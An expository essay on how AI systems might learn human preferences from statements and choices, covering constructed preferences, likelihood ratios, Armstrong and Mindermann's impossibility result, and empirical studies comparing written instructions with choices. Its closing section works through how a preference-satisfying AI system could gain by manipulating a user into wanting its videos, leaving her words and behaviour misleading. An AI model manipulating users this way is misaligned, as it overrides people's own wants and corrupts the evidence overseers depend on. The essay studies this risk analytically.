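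The sceptic can also argue that people often have no settled preference to report, and form one only when asked. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who ran experiments with bets. Suppose one bet offers a 95% chance of winning £4 and another a 30% chance of winning £13. The two bets pay almost the same on average, £3.80 and £3.90. Many people pick the safer bet when choosing between them, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each is worth. They seem to give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they set a price.

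An AI system that learned from such a person's choices would reach the opposite conclusion from one that learned from the prices she gave. Kanwal and Tran survey many similar results. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read the equivalent figure for how many die. The wording and order of survey questions also change people's answers.

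Constructed preferences are a problem for learning values from behaviour as well as from statements, since people can construct a preference by choosing between two bets. They probably matter most when people have not thought about a question before. Studies of how choosing something makes people like it more have found the clearest effects when people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The form of a question may sway a parent who has never compared two bets, but rewording a question is unlikely to stop her wanting her children to be safe.

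### What a report is worth as evidence

How often a statement is true and how much a listener learns from it are different things. To see why, suppose a village clinic wants to know whether a newly qualified doctor wants to stay for many years, and thinks the odds are even. Let G mean that she has this goal and S that she says so. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after she has spoken:

P(G | S) / P(not G | S) = [P(S | G) / P(S | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)].

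The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often people say they have a goal when they do than when they don't. Suppose that in a confidential survey, 80% of doctors with the goal would say they had it, and so would 20% of those without it. The ratio is 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

At a job interview, every applicant says they want to stay, whether or not they do. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the clinic learns nothing from the answer. This holds even if 95% of applicants do want to stay. Their answers would be true 95% of the time, but the clinic could have been 95% sure without asking.

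Now suppose the doctor has also bought a house in the village, and doctors who want to stay are three times as likely to buy one as those who do not. If the purchase is independent of her survey answer, the clinic can multiply the two ratios.

| What the clinic knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds that she wants to stay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her | None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Her answer at the interview | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
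| Her answer in the survey | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Her answer in the survey and the house | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

Statements can also be useful even if most of them are false. If only one doctor in 100 wants to work in Antarctica, and those who do are 20 times as likely to say so as those who don't, then a doctor who says so has a 17% chance of wanting to work there. A recruiter would still do far better to start with the doctors who say so.

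Independence here means that, once we know whether she wants to stay, her answer does not depend on whether she has bought the house. Suppose she says yes only because she has noticed that she bought a house. Someone who already knew about the house would then learn nothing from her answer, and should leave the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. This is the sceptic's argument in terms of evidence, and it succeeds only if people infer their goals entirely from things that observers can also see.

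Choosers did better than observers in the study by Morris and colleagues, which suggests that people have some information that observers lack. But the researchers judged both groups against weights that a computer had fitted to the same choices, so the study cannot show whether the choosers' reports would have added anything to what the computer could infer from the choices alone.

### Why behaviour does not solve the problem

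Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer a person's goals from behaviour without assuming something about how the person turns goals into actions. AI designers who distrust people's statements therefore cannot rely on behaviour alone instead.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, lists what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. So

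p(R) = π.

An observer can see an agent's policy, π, and wants to know its reward function, R. The theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

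| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | Planner | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher score | Tea |
| She is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower score | Tea |
| She is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores | Tea |

A helpful assistant should bring her tea if the first explanation is right and coffee if the second is right. If the third is right, it does not matter which it brings. Watching her for longer would not help, because π already covers everything she would do in every situation. The problem also arises for any realistic account of someone's goals and biases, not just for simple planners. If all the goals are reversed, and the planner is reversed so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same.

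When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A few extra lines can turn a program that reproduces the woman's behaviour into any of the explanations in the table. A realistic account would probably need a much longer program, because it would have to include many facts about her biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The program would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

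Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and critics dispute it. One objection is that the simplest program that produces human behaviour might contain people's real goals, just as the simplest explanation of the planets' movements contains real laws of physics. Physics has an equivalent of the indifferent explanation, a single law stating that everything happens as it does, yet physicists still find better explanations.

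The objection has some force against the indifferent explanation but not against the reversed one, which is only slightly longer than the realistic account, however short that account is. Physicists only want correct predictions, so a pair of cancelling minus signs makes no difference to them. Such a pair matters in value learning because the AI system would keep the goals and try to improve on the planner.

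Choosing a cautious policy cannot protect the system either. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, judged by what the person really wants. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the greatest possible under at least one reward function.

Yet people routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which observation alone could not have supplied, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

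Hidden mechanisms are therefore at least as much of a problem for someone who infers goals from behaviour. People cannot describe the planner, the process that turns a goal into behaviour, and an observer who does not know the planner cannot infer the goal from the behaviour.

Looking inside the mechanism might help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one of Bob's 990 possible hands would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to match his bet and see his cards. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's confidence, we would know that she wanted the money. But we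 would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards, and working that out takes assumptions too.

### Can statements supply the missing assumption?

We could ask the woman whether she wants tea, but formally her answer is just more behaviour. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that a system could explain her words in the same way as her other actions. It could treat "I like tea" as something she says to get what she wants, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech, rather than as evidence that she likes tea.

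A person's stated goals become evidence once we assume that people are usually sincere and have some idea of what they want. Suppose she is four times as likely to say she likes tea if she likes it as if she hates it. If we start from even odds, one such remark lowers the probability that she hates tea to 20%, and five independent remarks lower it to about 0.1%. But someone who thought she usually said the opposite of what she wanted would use a ratio of a quarter and become just as sure that she hated tea, and we can't tell from the remarks alone which ratio is right.

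The assumption that people are mostly sincere and informed is modest, and conversation would hardly be possible without it. It rules out the strangest explanations, but it does not determine which of a person's ordinary tendencies are goals and which are mistakes.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, teach an AI system to roughly distinguish preferences from biases. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, for instance, looks very much like a taste, because both make someone pay more for a particular chocolate. The system would then do well on cases like its examples and go badly wrong on others.

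Asking people which of their tendencies are mistakes does not fully settle this either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. They also cite research that people are partly blind to their own biases.

In a comment on Armstrong's article, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and also support a plan to make them harder to buy. People usually give more weight to the future when they say what they prefer than when they act. If the smoker's underlying preferences are the same in both cases, any difference between what he does and what he approves of must come from bias. Comparing them might therefore separate preferences from biases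 with fewer assumptions. But the comparison does not show whether the bias is in his actions or his approval. The smoker may be giving in to a craving when he buys cigarettes, or trying to sound responsible when he supports the plan.

### Comparing words with choices

Recent work on AI has focused on the opposite worry, that developers trust choices too much. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of three assumptions behind current methods: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people may act against their values because they have little choice or are trading one value off against another. Spizzirri (2026),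 in *The Specification Trap*, notes that the same choice between two answers from an AI model could reflect a deep moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the model.

Ellis and Huang compared the two sources. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang had the model, Claude Opus 4.5, predict these new choices from different kinds of information.

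| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that the AI model wrote from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The first 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The model gained nine percentage points from people's choices, slightly more than the six it gained from their instructions. When the questions were well chosen, two choices helped as much as the instructions did.

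The AI-written descriptions suggest that nearly all the useful information can be put into words, but that people had trouble finding the right words. Effort may partly explain this, because people wrote 239 characters on average and the model wrote 1,546. People also tended to mention the highest prize or the chance of winning, while the model more often wrote about expected value, the average amount a lottery would pay.

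Some of the lotteries tested for inconsistencies named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides the chances in the first by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference should not change. Among people who showed no such inconsistency, instructions predicted new choices about as well as earlier choices did. For each inconsistency a person showed, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower when the model used instructions and 2.6 points lower when it used choices. Perhaps people with more inconsistencies had more complicated preferences, which were harder to put into words.

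People also could not reliably tell which source represented them better. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions for 28%, and both worked equally well for the rest. Among the people for whom one source worked better, 56% picked that source when they had to decide which the AI model should use, which was not significantly more than chance.

The design favoured choices over written instructions, because Ellis and Huang judged both by how well they predicted further choices. If someone writes "avoid big risks" and then takes one on impulse, the instructions count as wrong even if they regret the choice. This is mostly not a problem for lotteries, since few people have ideals about them. For smoking or saving money, predicting what people will do could differ greatly from helping them do what they want.

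When a person's instructions and earlier choices pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An AI system's training may therefore affect how much weight it gives to people's statements, without its users knowing.

### Models of how people decide

If unknown planners are the obstacle, building models whose planners resemble real ones might help. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described simplifying the information. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient.

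Their model works in two stages. First it converts each feature of a patient, such as the number of dependents or the years of life a transplant is expected to add, into a score, using a curve that it learns separately for each decision-maker. Then it adds up the scores and compares the patients. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

P(A over B) = σ(Σ[hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

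where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the curve for that feature, and σ converts the total difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A straight line for hᵢ means that every extra dependent counts equally. A curve that jumps between zero and one and then stays flat means that only having dependents matters.

The shape of a model can matter even when it agrees with another model on most cases. Suppose one model gives a patient a point for each dependent and another gives two points for having any, and both add a point for each decade of life the patient would gain. Both rank a patient with two dependents and one decade to gain above a patient with no dependents and two decades to gain. But they disagree when one patient has four dependents and one decade to gain and the other has one dependent and three decades to gain. The first model favors the patient with four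 dependents, 5 to 4, and the second favors the patient with one, 5 to 3. An AI system using the wrong model could match its user's choices for months and then choose the wrong patient.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on the decisions of 55 people in two studies, and on simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
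| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model, which uses straight lines | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's decisions no better than straight lines did, or barely better, but its curves are easier to interpret. For one simulated decision-maker, it correctly recovered a rule that gave one point for having any dependents and another for waiting more than six years. For a real participant, it suggested that the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. But nobody knows this participant's true rule, and the models' accuracy was too similar to show that the two-stage model describes it best.

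People's own accounts could help here. The researchers got the idea of thresholds and counting from interviews, and a participant could look at the curves and say whether they seemed right. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose checking such accounts in several ways, for instance by tracking which information people look at first, or by changing a feature that someone calls important and seeing whether their choices change. They accept that people sometimes misreport their reasoning, but think the reports are informative enough to reduce the number of choices a system needs to observe.

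Keswani and colleagues also consider what to do when words and choices conflict. A hiring manager might say that she values applicants from a wide range of universities, but keep choosing graduates of the most famous ones. A system trained on her choices would copy this pattern. It could instead show her the pattern, which she might not have noticed, and ask whether she wants to change the model or her own decisions. Her answer could show whether she regards the pattern as a mistake, but it would not be conclusive, since she might be embarrassed to defend it.

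Many people seem to want systems that reason as they do. In a survey of 150 people in the United States, 87% could think of situations where they would prefer an AI system that reasoned like a thoughtful person over an equally accurate one that reasoned differently or could not explain itself. Most preferred such a system for moral dilemmas, bail decisions and medical allocation, though not for every task.

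### Preferences that change during learning

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's goals stay fixed while the system learns them, but Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems also change what people want. Video recommendations can turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over a weekend, and people may come to depend on an AI companion for emotional support. In one experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, even simple programs increased overall cooperation in a network by encouraging it between selected pairs of people.

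They propose that designers should pay attention to how a system changes people's preferences over time, and ask whether people would endorse the changes on reflection and whether manipulation caused them. Their paper offers this framework but does not test it experimentally. It is hard to say which changes are bad, since schools and doctors also try to change people's preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why a system that tries to satisfy people might have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose that fully satisfying a woman's present wants is worth 10 points. The system could instead turn her into someone who wants only to watch its videos. Satisfying this new want is easy, and would be worth 100 points if it counted as what she really wanted. If only her old wants count, the result is worth 5 points. A system that gives the new want a 10% chance of being the one that counts would expect

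0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 points,

so it would choose to change her. (The figures are only for illustration.) Afterwards, both her behaviour and her words would suggest that it had given her what she wanted.

In this situation, a sincere, accurate statement can be useless as evidence of what someone wanted before using the system. If the system makes nearly everyone say they want more videos, whatever they wanted earlier, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the doctor at her interview. A user's choices are no better as evidence, since the system has changed them too. Designers would need to know what the user said and did before she started using the system, or what similar people who have never used it say they want.
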